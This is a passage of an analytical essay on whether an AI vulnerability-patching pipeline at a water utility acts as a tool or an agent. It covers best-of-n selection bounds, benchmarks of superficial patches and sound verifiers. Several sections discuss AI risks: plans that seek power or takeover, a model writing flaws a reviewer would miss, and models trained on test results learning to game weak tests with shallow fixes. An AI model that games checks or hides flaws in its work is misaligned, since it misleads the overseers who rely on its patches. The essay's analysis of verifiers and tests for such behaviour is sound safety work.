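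### How much pressure *n* candidates apply

Because the baseline is a selection process, it is possible to put a number on how hard it selects. The standard model is best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* independent outputs from a model, scores them all and keeps the highest. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs that survive selection and the model's ordinary outputs. If *P*₁(*y*) is the probability that the model writes output *y* in one attempt, and *P*ₙ(*y*) is the probability that *y* is the best of *n*, then the divergence is the average of

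log [*P*ₙ(*y*) / *P*₁(*y*)]

over the outputs that win. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A value of zero means that selection has changed nothing.

The formula for best-of-*n* takes only a few steps. Rank everything the model might write from worst to best, and let *u* be an output's position on a scale from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of *n* samples lands below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so its density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, or log *n* + (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*. That last average is −1/*n*, which gives

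log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This is 1.4 nats for ten patches, 5.9 for a thousand, and 10.5 for a hundred thousand, so ten thousand times as much search adds about nine nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that no two outputs tie, but a pass/fail test produces ties constantly. In one of their examples, a model gives two answers with equal probability and the scorer prefers one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws. By the same reasoning, if a fraction *p* of samples pass a test, the ceiling is log(1/*p*). Three of the utility's ten patches passed, which suggests a ceiling of about 1.2 nats.

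In the first variant, the model writes each patch independently and the bench only passes or fails it, so every patch that passes is a random draw from the passing patches this model tends to write. With a hundred thousand attempts, the engineer is much more likely to get some patch for a difficult bug, but that patch will be no stranger than one that passed among the first ten. The pressure does increase if the bench also ranks the passing patches, by speed for example, or if the system uses the logs to guide its next attempt.

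Averages can hide rare events, so a bound on individual outputs is useful too. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives limits for the Rényi divergences, a family of related measures that put more weight on rare outputs as a parameter called the order increases. At infinite order, the limit is log *n*, so choosing the best of *n* outputs can make no output more than *n* times as likely. If a model would write a particular sabotaged patch once in a billion attempts, choosing the best of a thousand raises the chance to one in a million at most. Choosing the best of a hundred thousand could raise it to one in ten thousand.

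None of these figures is evidence about goals. The formula depends only on *n*, so the bound is the same whether the scorer ranks patches by security or by length. The formula compares two distributions of text and has no term for the live server. It also takes the model as given, so when *n* = 1 the divergence is zero, whether the model can write a perfect patch on its first attempt or has acquired an aim of its own in training. Beirami and colleagues care about the divergence because a small value implies that the selected outputs preserve most of the original model's capabilities.

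### The argument that the search is the danger

Yudkowsky thinks that asking whether a system is an agent is the wrong way to judge whether it is dangerous. In a 2021 debate, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that an AI might be safer if it only wrote plans for people to read, and Yudkowsky asked why that would make it safer. He argued that if a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email.

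His argument has three premises:

1. The outputs most worth having are ones that people cannot design for themselves.
2. Finding them takes a strong search through possible actions and their consequences.
3. A strong search selects outputs for their effects, and the reader may not foresee all of those effects.

If all three hold, the danger comes with the output, whoever carries it out.

Raemon's LessWrong post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) expands on the third premise in a dialogue based on a conversation with John Wentworth. The Wentworth character imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. In his view, even before anyone chooses or acts on a plan, most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, usually in ways hostile to human values, because specifying human values takes far more information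 than specifying a plan for gaining power. A person could read the plans and discard the bad ones, but would have to recognise them and might have to read a great many before finding a good one.

The argument concludes that planners and agents share the dangerous part, not that a planner is an agent. Showing that a system is a tool would therefore not show that it is safe. Yudkowsky allowed that a system that solved only hypothetical problems might be somewhat less dangerous, but anyone could give it the real world as its next hypothetical problem without otherwise changing it.

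### Four programs that search

Software engineers have used strong search for decades without much fear of it, so familiar programs are a reasonable test of the premises. The four used here are a fuzzer, a chess program, the utility's patch generator, and a SAT solver, which looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula.

The first premise is true of the SAT solver and the chess program, since nobody can solve a formula with a million variables by hand and no grandmaster can match the best chess software. It is only half true of the fuzzer, because anyone could type the malformed login request that crashes the server, but few people would have the patience to find it. It is mostly false of the patch generator. The utility's engineer could probably write a length check in an afternoon, and uses the model because it is quicker. The premise will fit patch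 generators better as utilities give them harder repairs.

The SAT solver also meets the second premise, at least as far as strong search goes. A modern solver uses what it learns from each dead end to decide which variable to try next, so its search also contains Demski's controller. A good fuzzer similarly keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the program and alters them further. But neither program searches through consequences in the wider world, and a chess program considers only consequences on the board. The baseline patch generator hardly searches at all, since ten samples and a pass mark amount to about one nat. Most of the optimization behind its patches happened during training, so anyone applying Yudkowsky's argument to it should look at how the vendor trained the model before considering the number of patches.

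The four programs differ on the third premise. A satisfying assignment does nothing except make a formula true, and a short program can confirm that it does. Surprises come from mismatches between the formula and the situation it represents. For example, if a hospital uses a solver to draw up its rota and nobody has written a rule about sharing the night shifts, the solver may give them all to one nurse.

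A fuzzer is designed to find effects that nobody foresaw. The harm an input does depends heavily on who runs it and where. The same login request can crash a disposable copy in the sandbox or disable the monitoring of a town's water. That counts against the claim that it makes no difference who executes an output, although a file of working attacks is dangerous to leave unsecured.

Chess supports Yudkowsky on this point. A cheat who copies moves from a hidden phone beats a grandmaster as thoroughly as the program would if it moved the pieces itself. Having a human play the moves doesn't protect the opponent, because the cheat cannot tell what the moves are for. But the harm is limited to the game, because the program searches only over legal moves.

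The search may pick a patch that has effects nobody expected once it is installed. Suppose the model's patch stops the attack by refusing all logins from outside the utility's offices. If the functional tests all log in from an office address, the patch passes, and the technician on call that weekend cannot access the pumps remotely. We can explain this without attributing an aim to the model. An engineer reading the patch would also have a good chance of noticing the problem, but not if the patch rewrote the whole login system.

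Ngo made a similar objection in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* He replaced "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster, through proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. The structure of the argument stays the same each time, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. The argument therefore needs a further premise about which tasks are dangerous. Another commenter proposed that danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo agreed that this made sense, but asked why the line should fall at one level of difficulty rather than at half or twice that level.

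Some commenters thought that even chess was unsafe in the limit, because an arbitrarily powerful system told only to beat the grandmaster might seize more computers or drug the grandmaster. Ngo accepted this but was asking how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would have to be.

The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, is now a real test case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026, working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to write a readable version, but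 it ran past 250,000 pages and he gave up on it as unreadable.

This proof was far beyond human design and nobody can follow it, but mathematicians can rely on it because they only needed it to be valid, and the check establishes that. Yudkowsky had allowed for a result like this in the 2021 debate, when he said his view did not rule out a fairly shallow system proving a hard theorem in machine-readable form through breadth of memory and depth of search. The proof is weaker evidence for Ngo's hope that such work needs little agency, because Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use as an agent.

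### Scores over code and scores over outcomes

The proof and the chess program both suggest, in reply to Yudkowsky, that a search selects only for what its score measures. The utility's bench scores how a patched program behaves in a sandbox. If two patches behave identically there, but one would also open a path into the rest of the network once installed, they get the same score and the search does not favour the harmful one. If one in a million of the model's passing patches has this flaw, so does one in a million of the patches that reach the engineer, however many the model writes.

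The result would be different if the utility asked for whatever would produce the fewest outages next year and scored each proposal on a simulation of the whole organisation, including its staff. A proposal that misled the engineer into postponing some risky maintenance might then score better than an honest repair. A harder search would be more likely to find such a proposal, even if the software couldn't act. Yudkowsky's argument describes this situation.

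The reply is sound for a SAT solver, and it holds for the baseline as long as the score depends only on code. Ordinary product development can make the score depend on other things. For example, if a vendor retrained the model on engineers' approvals, a patch could score higher just by looking better to engineers. A utility might also rank patches by how the live server performed after earlier installations. Neither change would show up in the number of candidates or in the KL bound.

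We also can't tell what is happening inside the proposer from a score over code. A SAT solver has no representation of engineers, whereas a language model has learned a great deal about them. Yudkowsky compares this to building an AI that drives red cars, which may never drive a blue one but almost certainly could because the skills are so similar. Similarly, a model that can work out how an attacker would get past a login check has much of what it needs to write a vulnerability that a reviewer would miss. The bench gives it no reason to do so, but its training might have given it one, and the bound of *n* limits only how far selection can amplify any such tendency.

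How much this should worry the utility depends on how ambitious its requests are. Yudkowsky was discussing feats large enough to prevent a global catastrophe, and he agreed that AI systems already outperformed people at many tasks without being able to search in a dangerously general way. Repairing a login server is a modest task by comparison, and a test bench can measure most of what the utility wants from the repair. Vaccine design is harder to keep within those limits. Laboratory tests are only a rough guide to what happens in patients, so designers have good reason to score a protein on the predicted number of infections it would prevent, rather than on how strongly it binds to its target. The more that prediction accounts for how doctors and the public would respond, the better Yudkowsky's argument applies, even if the system only prints a sequence.

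## What a fixed verifier limits and what it lets through

Much of the case for treating the water utility's pipeline as a tool depends on the idea that the whole system stays within the limits set by its check. If a search favours only what the test bench measures, then the bench should confine any model that cannot alter it, however capable the model becomes.

The claim holds only if the model cannot change the check, the check is *sound*, and the requirement it tests is *adequate*. Suppose the utility requires that the login server never write past the end of its reserved block of memory. The check is sound if every patch it accepts meets this requirement. The requirement is adequate if the utility would want any patch that meets it.

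The utility's bench is fixed but not sound, because it replays a single malformed login and an attacker may find another that triggers the same fault. A mathematical proof that no login can cause the overflow would be sound. But a server that refuses every login would also meet that requirement, so the requirement would be inadequate unless it also said that technicians must be able to log in.

A vendor can fairly easily show that a check is fixed, since an auditor only has to confirm that the model has no write access to the test files. But confirming that doesn't show which patches the tests accept.

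### Better search against a sound check

The best support for the claim comes from Lu's *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026). If a coding agent solves more problems after an update, it may have become better at finding solutions that the verifier would always have accepted, or the verifier may now accept solutions to problems that used to be out of reach. Either change can raise a benchmark score by the same amount, and Lu works out what evidence would distinguish them.

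In Lu's framework, a task *x* might be a faulty program and its specification, and *z* a proposed patch. A relation *R*(*x*, *z*) holds when the patch is correct. A patch gets through if the permissions allow it and a final checker accepts it. The permissions cover what the agent may edit and what extra help it may use. Lu assumes soundness, which means that *R*(*x*, *z*) holds for any patch that gets through.

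Lu then defines a system's native reach, *L*, as the set of tasks for which some solution would pass under the default permissions. Its frontier, *F*, is the set of tasks for which some solution would pass under any permissions its rules allow.

The main theorem compares an old system with its successor and makes two assumptions:

1. Wherever the new checker would accept a solution, the old checker would have accepted one too.
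2. The new system's default permissions allow nothing that the old system's rules could not have allowed.

It follows that *L*(new) lies inside *F*(old). For any task the new system can solve by default, the old rules could have allowed the same submission and the old checker would have accepted a solution, so the task was already within the old frontier. This holds however good the new system's search is. If a successor solves a task outside the old frontier, somebody must have loosened the checker or widened the permissions.

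Lu illustrated the theorem with very small programs. Each takes four or eight true-or-false inputs and combines them in pairs through a fixed tree of operators. Each operator can be AND, OR or XOR, and all start as AND. A task is a complete truth table, and a repair succeeds if the program's output matches the table on every input.

With eight inputs there are seven operators. If a repair may change all seven, the possible programs cover 3⁷ = 2,187 different truth tables, and Lu set each of them as a target. Blind search tried candidates in a fixed order. Guided search followed the same order, but for each rejected candidate the verifier also returned an input on which it had failed, and the search skipped every later candidate that would fail on that input too. Blind search needed 1,094 verifier calls on average, while guided search needed 10.42 and never more than 35. Both reached all 2,187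 targets. Guided search did not extend the list of solvable tasks in any of the experiment's 36,864 paired runs, which covered both program sizes, two sets of permissions and sixteen orderings of the candidates.

Permissions did change the list of possible targets. If a repair may alter only the four operators that read the inputs directly, just 81 targets are possible. These exclude a program that outputs 1 when the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are. That program should output 1 when the first four inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. But AND, OR and XOR all return 0 when both their inputs are 0, so the second half of the tree returns 0 whatever operators it contains. The operator at the top of the tree is an AND that the repair may not change, so it returns 0 too, and no search can find a permitted repair that produces this program.

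This is a toy example with no language model and a full list of candidates fixed in advance, and its count of verifier calls leaves out the work of filtering. The theorem doesn't depend on the example, though, and it gives the claim about boundedness a precise form that the utility could use.

The test bench is only part of the boundary. If the utility lets the model edit the firewall settings as well as the source code, the frontier may grow even if the tests don't change. Lu proves that moving a restriction from the permissions into the checker, or vice versa, leaves the set of solvable tasks unchanged. A ban on editing the password module works equally well in either place, but an auditor who reads only the test files could miss a ban set in the permissions.

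*L* and *F* are sets of tasks, so the theorem limits which bugs can receive an accepted fix, but not which of several acceptable fixes the engineer receives. Soundness guarantees that each of these fixes satisfies *R*, and anything *R* leaves out depends on the proposer.

### How many accepted patches are correct

Few test benches are sound, so the utility needs to know how many of the patches that pass are wrong. Let *p* be the share of the model's patches that are correct, *t* the probability that the bench accepts a correct patch, and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A patch is both correct and accepted with probability *pt*, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of accepted patches that are correct is therefore

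*pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Suppose the model writes 100 patches, 20 of them correct, and the bench accepts all 20. If it also accepts 5 per cent of the 80 wrong ones, 4 wrong patches get through, and 20 of the 24 accepted patches (83 per cent) are correct. If it accepts half of the wrong ones, 40 get through, and only 20 of the 60 accepted patches (33 per cent) are correct.

The utility cannot infer these quantities from its own results. Three of its ten patches passed, which is the expected number if 30 per cent of the model's patches are correct and the bench is perfect, but also if every patch is wrong and the bench passes 30 per cent of them.

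The same bench gives much worse results on harder bugs. If *f* is still 5 per cent but only one patch in a hundred is correct, about 17 per cent of the accepted patches are correct. When the model cannot fix a bug at all, a larger search makes it more likely that a wrong patch will pass. If the bench accepts only one bad patch in ten thousand, a hundred thousand attempts will produce about ten patches that pass, all of them wrong. Ten attempts would almost certainly have produced none, and the engineer would have known that the bug was still open.

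Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made a related argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), when many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its code passed the unit tests. They noted that resampling does not reduce the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, which is why the formula contains no *n*. On two standard sets of short programming exercises, the weaker models' accepted answers were also wrong more often than the stronger models', so no number of retries would let a weaker model match the first-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. This limit follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any model and not only to the now-obsolete ones they tested.

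Their argument covers independent attempts. CodeMender and similar systems use the results of one test to write the next patch, which can raise the false-acceptance rate *f* itself. That rate is an average over the wrong patches that a particular proposer writes, so it depends on the proposer as well as the bench. For example, a first patch might fail, with the log showing an illegal write at a certain line. The model adds a length check just above that line, and the second patch passes. But the real mistake may be in another file, where the program calculated the length wrongly. In that case, the model has used the log to replace a wrong patch that the bench rejected with another wrong patch that it accepts.

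Feedback does not always make a wrong program more likely. If Lu's guided search and a blind search ran against the same incomplete truth table, both would return the first candidate on the list that matched its rows, and the guided search would find it sooner. A language model has no fixed list. It writes a new candidate in response to the log, and the easiest one to write is often a small change near the reported line.

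Checking a patch several times reduces only random error. Google could run CodeMender's language-model judge many times and take the majority verdict. Lu proves that if a checker gives the right verdict on a submission at least two-thirds of the time, the majority of 101 independent checks is wrong less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But "right" here means whatever verdict the checker tends to give, so if a judge usually accepts a superficial guard as a repair, the majority will accept it almost every time. Repeated calls to one model are also not independent, since they share the model's blind spots.

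### PatchBench

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a weak check overstates AI agents' ability to repair C and C++ programs. It starts from an older benchmark, SEC-bench, which gives an agent a vulnerable program and one input that crashes it, and accepts the repair if that input no longer causes a crash. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 per cent of SEC-bench's 300 tasks.

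One of those tasks concerns mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. It compiles a Ruby program into bytecode, which its virtual machine then runs. The compiler is supposed to pass up to fourteen function arguments separately and pack fifteen or more into one array. For one kind of assignment, it compared its count with the wrong number and left fifteen arguments unpacked. The virtual machine treats a call with fifteen arguments as containing an array, so it read an ordinary value as if it were the address of one.

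The crash happens in the virtual machine, so the crash report points there, but mruby's developers corrected the number in the compiler. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value is an array. This stops the reported crash, but similar assignments to an array go through another routine and still read memory they shouldn't. Worse, if the first argument happens to be an array, the new check passes, and the program treats that array as the whole list of arguments and silently computes the wrong answer.

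The agents generally patched code close to the crash. In 92 of the SEC-bench tasks, the developers' fix was outside the functions listed in the crash report, yet 64 per cent of the Codex patches for those tasks changed a listed function. Shen and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the patches from three agents were nearly identical to the historical fix, which suggests that the models reproduced it from their training data.

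Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to close both loopholes. Its 213 tasks come from 32 real projects, and in every task the correct fix is outside the functions in the crash report. They moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code so the historical patch would no longer apply. They also prepared a reference patch for each task by hand.

A patch must pass security and behaviour checks. For security, fuzzers generate variants of the crashing input, and none of these variants may cause a memory error. For behaviour, the patched program must handle harmless inputs without new memory errors, give the same output on them as the reference version, and pass every project unit test that the reference version passes.

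Of the 11 agents Shen and colleagues ran, the best three stopped the supplied crash in over 97 per cent of tasks but solved only 57 to 59 per cent under the full checks. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks. Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 a task increased its solve rate only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent, so a larger budget would not have closed the gap.

These results also allow an estimate of *f* for the crash test alone. If a solved task counts as a correct patch, *p* is the share of tasks solved, *t* is 1, and subtraction gives the remaining figures.

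| Agent and model | Stops the supplied crash | Solves the task | Failed tasks that still pass the crash test (*f*) | Patches passing the crash test that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 93% | 61% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 96% | 59% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 95% | 58% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 93% | 44% |
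| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 38% | 54% |

The last two rows use the same framework and crash test. GPT-5 solved more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the crash test rejected hardly any of its failures, so a GPT-5 patch that passed was less likely to be correct than a Gemini patch that passed. Some of Gemini's failures may be runs that left no working patch, which would make its *f* look lower. Even so, *f* is not a constant that the utility could measure once and reuse for every agent. The agents all had the crashing input to test against while they worked, and most of them became very good at passing the crash test.

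The utility's bench is better than the crash test alone because it also runs functional tests, but it is still much weaker than PatchBench, which also compares outputs with a reference version. Removing only that comparison raised the agents' scores by 8.1 percentage points on average. Shen and colleagues examined the 18 Codex patches that had failed only that comparison and found that none had fixed the vulnerability. A utility cannot run this comparison because it has no correct patch to compare with. It could compare the patched server with the old one, but then the bench would also flag changes that a good patch is supposed to make.

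PatchBench's own checks also let through incomplete fixes. On manual review, 7.1 per cent of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the fault in place, as did 6.8 per cent of those from Atlantis, a system built for the US government's AI Cyber Challenge. In their own tests of coding agents, Atlantis's developers found that about a fifth of the patches from the best configuration passed all the automated validation but were wrong (Team Atlanta, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*). Newer models would probably solve more of these tasks, but they might also be better at satisfying a weak test on the tasks they fail.

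### The FLAWED study and its critics

In a study by Mierczuk and colleagues at the password-manager company 1Password, few patches fully succeeded. This result seems to support the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than PatchBench, and the dispute over the study shows how hard it is to grade patches.

The study used six vulnerabilities that became public between late March and mid-May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training. Each needed changes in several places. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts in total. After removing 400 in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix, the study classified 26.0 per cent as clean repairs. Another 20.1 per cent fixed the vulnerability but damaged something else, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9 per cent left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

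More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). In Spring AI, a software library, user input could reach a component that executes expressions. Both models often disabled certain characters in the input instead of replacing the component with a restricted one, which would have been a proper fix. Disabling characters blocks the attack the model was shown, but another input may still get through.

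The study tested models in three modes. In one-shot mode the model wrote a single patch, in validator-assisted mode it revised its patch with the help of a check, and in free mode it explored freely. Comparing these modes would help show whether feedback from a verifier produces better patches or only patches that pass, but 1Password's summary reports the results by the quality of the instructions, not by mode. When the guidance was wrong about the cause or the fix, clean repairs fell to 15 per cent.

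Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, replied in September with *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for developers, Trail of Bits found that some prompts instructed the models to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 per cent) blocked the supplied exploit.

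The 86 per cent and 26 per cent figures are compatible because blocking one exploit is a much lower standard than repairing the fault, as Wheeler says Trail of Bits itself made clear. A gap of this size is what one would expect after PatchBench. The complaint about the prompts is more damaging, because most developers would not give a model a false diagnosis and also prevent it from running anything. 1Password has since said that its constraints may have limited what the models could produce, though it intended them to represent plausible working conditions.

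Other criticisms concern the study's grading. The same two models did most of it, each grading its own patches and the other's. A hostile post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, quotes figures from the paper. The automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own review 65.9 per cent of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, the answer key was the maintainers' first fix, which contained a bug. The models reproduced that bug in 248 patches. The graders were a fixed verifier that nobody had tampered with, but they caught the bug in only 24 of those patches and passed the rest.

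Misleading prompts make the models look worse than they are, while a grader that misses bugs makes them look better, so it isn't clear whether 26 per cent is too high or too low. The accounts also disagree on how the models did with good guidance. 1Password gives 31 per cent and flyingpenguin quotes 65.0 per cent, perhaps because 1Password updated the paper in October.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the study overlooked most earlier research and used "peer review" to describe comments from three colleagues in the industry. Hussain also notes that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a programme whose patches the study criticises, and that everyone who wrote the study had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits. The finding that the models block the attack they are shown but miss other routes to the same fault is better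 supported, because it comes from reading the patches and PatchBench found it independently.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker comes close to the sound verifier that Lu's theorem assumes. The proposer writes code together with a formal proof that the code meets a specification, and a small trusted program checks every step of the proof. If the code can break the specification, no valid proof exists. Setting *f* to zero in the formula gives 100 per cent for any *p* above zero, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts uses more computing time but does not fill the engineer's queue with bad patches.

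Language models have become good at writing such proofs. In Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced verified code for 95.0 per cent of 423 specifications, using the proof language Lean and up to 50 model calls per problem. Programmers had already verified an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and several cryptographic libraries, but each took much expert labour, which is why verified software is still rare.

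The remaining gap is in the specification. Mathematicians mostly avoid this difficulty because they can write a statement such as the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines and agree that those lines say what they mean. To specify a login server, someone would have to write down who may log in, from where, how long a session lasts and what happens when a connection drops halfway through. If the specification omits the requirement to record failed attempts, a model could remove that record while repairing the overflow, and the verifier would still accept the proof.

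Having the model draft the specification as well would save work, but the model would then be writing part of its own check. An engineer would have to read the specification as carefully as a patch, and the verifier would count as fixed only once somebody had approved the specification.

A modest specification can still be useful. The utility could ask for a proof of memory safety alone, which would rule out every flaw of the kind the researcher reported. It would then rely on ordinary tests for the rest of the server's behaviour, and those tests can pass faulty code.

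Nobody can write a formal specification of how a patient's immune system will respond to a vaccine, so a proof about a vaccine protein would be only as reliable as the biological model behind it.

### Unreliable, or an agent?

A weak verifier makes the utility's pipeline unreliable but does not by itself make it an agent, because soundness and agency vary independently. Lu's guided search adapts each step to the verifier's feedback and returns only correct programs. The baseline model writes ten patches without seeing any results, and some wrong ones may still pass. If adapting to a check is a sign of agency, as it is for Kenton and colleagues, then Lu's search shows more agency than the less reliable baseline.

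The weakness does change the utility's safety case. If the check were sound and adequate, it wouldn't matter whether the model had aims of its own, because any patch that passed would be acceptable. With an unsound check, many wrong patches can pass, and the model's tendencies affect which of them reaches the engineer. The original claim therefore fails for the ordinary test bench, even though the model cannot change the bench.

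Most of the failures in PatchBench look like poor diagnosis. A guard that stops one crash but misses another serves no obvious purpose, and hurried human programmers write such guards too. But training could also produce the same guard at the same line. Developers train models partly by rewarding code that passes tests, so a model might learn to aim at passing and settle for a superficial patch when it could have found the fault.

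The utility could try to separate them by giving the model the same bug twice. The second prompt would add that hidden tests will use other attacks, but nothing more about the bug. If the patches improve, the model could have done better the first time and was probably fitting its work to the expected test. If they stay the same, the likelier explanation is that it does not understand the bug.

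## What memory within and between jobs changes

Giving a model the same bug twice can also show whether the system has a memory. If the utility doesn't change the prompt and the system does other work in between, a change in the kind of patches it writes means that it has carried information over. A patching system can carry information forward in a working record, in notes, in the code it has already changed, or in the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its outputs). The baseline has no working record or notes, and its weights are frozen, but the code it has already changed can still carry information forward.

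### Four places where state can build up

A working record lets a system continue a job where it left off. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists open files, partial plans and the hypotheses the system is testing as parts of this record. In CodeMender's loop, it would include the last failed patch and the log of that failure. The record can be stored outside the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's service for long-running agents, which writes every event to a log that the system can add to but not rewrite. If the program that calls the model crashes, a new copy of the program reads the log and resumes the job. Each patch can influence the next one in the same job until the operator deletes the record.

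Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets its model Claude keep notes between conversations in files it can create, read, update and delete. Anthropic has also added a scheduled process called dreaming, which looks for patterns in past sessions and reorganises the notes. Customers can let it rewrite the notes automatically or review each change first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Codex Security, a patching product that finds flaws, tests them in a sandbox and proposes fixes, also carries state between jobs. It keeps a written threat model of where a project is most exposed to attack. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* explains that when a user changes the severity of a finding, the product can revise the threat model and use the new version in later scans. An earlier output can therefore influence later ones through a document that people can read and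 edit.

Even in the baseline, the codebase carries information from one job to the next, because each patch the engineer installs becomes part of the source code that the model reads for the next bug. The next patch may call the earlier patch's functions, copy its style or rely on a mistaken comment in it. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts language-model memory into the context window, external stores and weights, with no separate category for work that a system reads back. But developers do use such work as memory. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* reports that Anthropic has its coding agent leave artifacts for the next session, because each session starts with no memory of the last. In the baseline, only approved patches can influence later jobs this way, since a rejected patch never enters the code.

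Finally, a vendor can update the weights using people's decisions to accept or reject earlier outputs. Those decisions then affect every later output, possibly for other customers too, and their effect is the hardest to undo. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates memory outside the model as the easiest to trace and delete, and memory inside it as the hardest. If the utility finds a bad lesson in a notes file, it can delete the line, but removing the same lesson from the weights may require retraining.

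### A test for carried state

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) gives a precise way to describe the difference that state makes. An oracle here is a black box that a program queries. A stationary oracle draws every response to a query *q* from the same probability distribution *D*(*q*), so repeating a query can produce a different response. The oracle can still be complicated inside, with several models or a fixed retrieval procedure, and the query can include records of earlier exchanges.

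In Wang's definition, an agentic oracle has a hidden state *h* and may have access to an environment in some state *e*. Each call produces a response *r* and a new hidden state *h*′, drawn jointly from a distribution that depends on the query *q*, *h* and *e*. The caller sees only *r*. The probability of a given response to the same query can therefore change between calls, because *h* or *e* can change. If only one hidden state is possible and nothing outside the query changes between calls, the oracle behaves like a stationary one.

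Wang uses these definitions mainly to compare resource use, since a stationary oracle needs the relevant history again with each query while an agentic one can retain it. They can also be used to design a test. The utility could keep one old bug as a reference and request 200 patches for it. After the system had worked on ordinary jobs for a month, the utility could send exactly the same query another 200 times. Each request in a batch should start from the same saved copy of the system, because earlier requests might otherwise alter its state. If 30 per cent of the first batch added a length check, chance alone could easily move that figure by up to nine percentage points in the second batch, so the utility would need more patches to detect a smaller change.

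The baseline passes this test because the model is frozen and gets everything it uses from the query. It would pass even if the engineer had installed a dozen patches during the month, as long as the utility sent the old source code again, since sending the current code would make it a different query.

When the pipeline carries notes forward, whether it is stationary depends on where one draws the boundary. If the utility's own script pastes the notes into the prompt, the notes are part of the query and the model is still stationary. The model, script and notes together are not stationary, because the same bug report now leads to different patches. If the boundary is drawn around everything that runs between one human decision and the next, it includes the notes, so the memory variant is not stationary.

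We can learn little about a product from its vendor's assurance that the underlying model is stateless. Wang proves that a program calling a stationary oracle can do the bookkeeping needed to reproduce the behaviour of an agentic oracle built on it, provided the agentic oracle's workings are fully known. Anthropic's session log is a practical example of such bookkeeping.

Failing the test shows that a system keeps state, but that is not enough to make it an agent. A patch generator that used one coding style on odd-numbered calls and another on even-numbered ones would fail without pursuing any goal. Wang counts an oracle as agentic if it has either autonomous goal-directed control or access to an environment, and hidden state alone meets neither condition. CodeMender works with a debugger and a sandbox, so it would qualify even if Google erased everything after each job and the system passed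 the test.

Wang's rule is useful for analysing costs but sets a low bar for agency, because read-only access is enough. Under the rule, the baseline might become agentic if the model looked up the source code in the utility's repository instead of receiving it from an engineer, and it is hard to see why that should change a safety case.

### Does an agent need to persist?

Foster, Bent, and Franklin and Graesser all require an agent to persist in some form. Two hard cases show how much of this requirement to keep.

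Suppose the utility asks for a secure login server and the system works on it for three days. It maps the network, writes a diagnostic program, abandons two approaches and produces a patch. The utility then erases the system's record of the job. If a whole job counts as one interaction, the system would fail Bent's requirement, because it keeps nothing between interactions. But it spent three days choosing steps towards a goal, and erasing the record doesn't change that. A person who lost all memory of a project after finishing it would still have been an agent while working on it.

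An agent does not need memory between jobs, but it does need some state within a job, because later steps of a plan have to take account of earlier ones. This requirement excludes very few systems, since even a language model writing one long answer uses its earlier words to choose later ones. The operator also decides how long a job is, and could define one as a single patch or as a year of defending the server.

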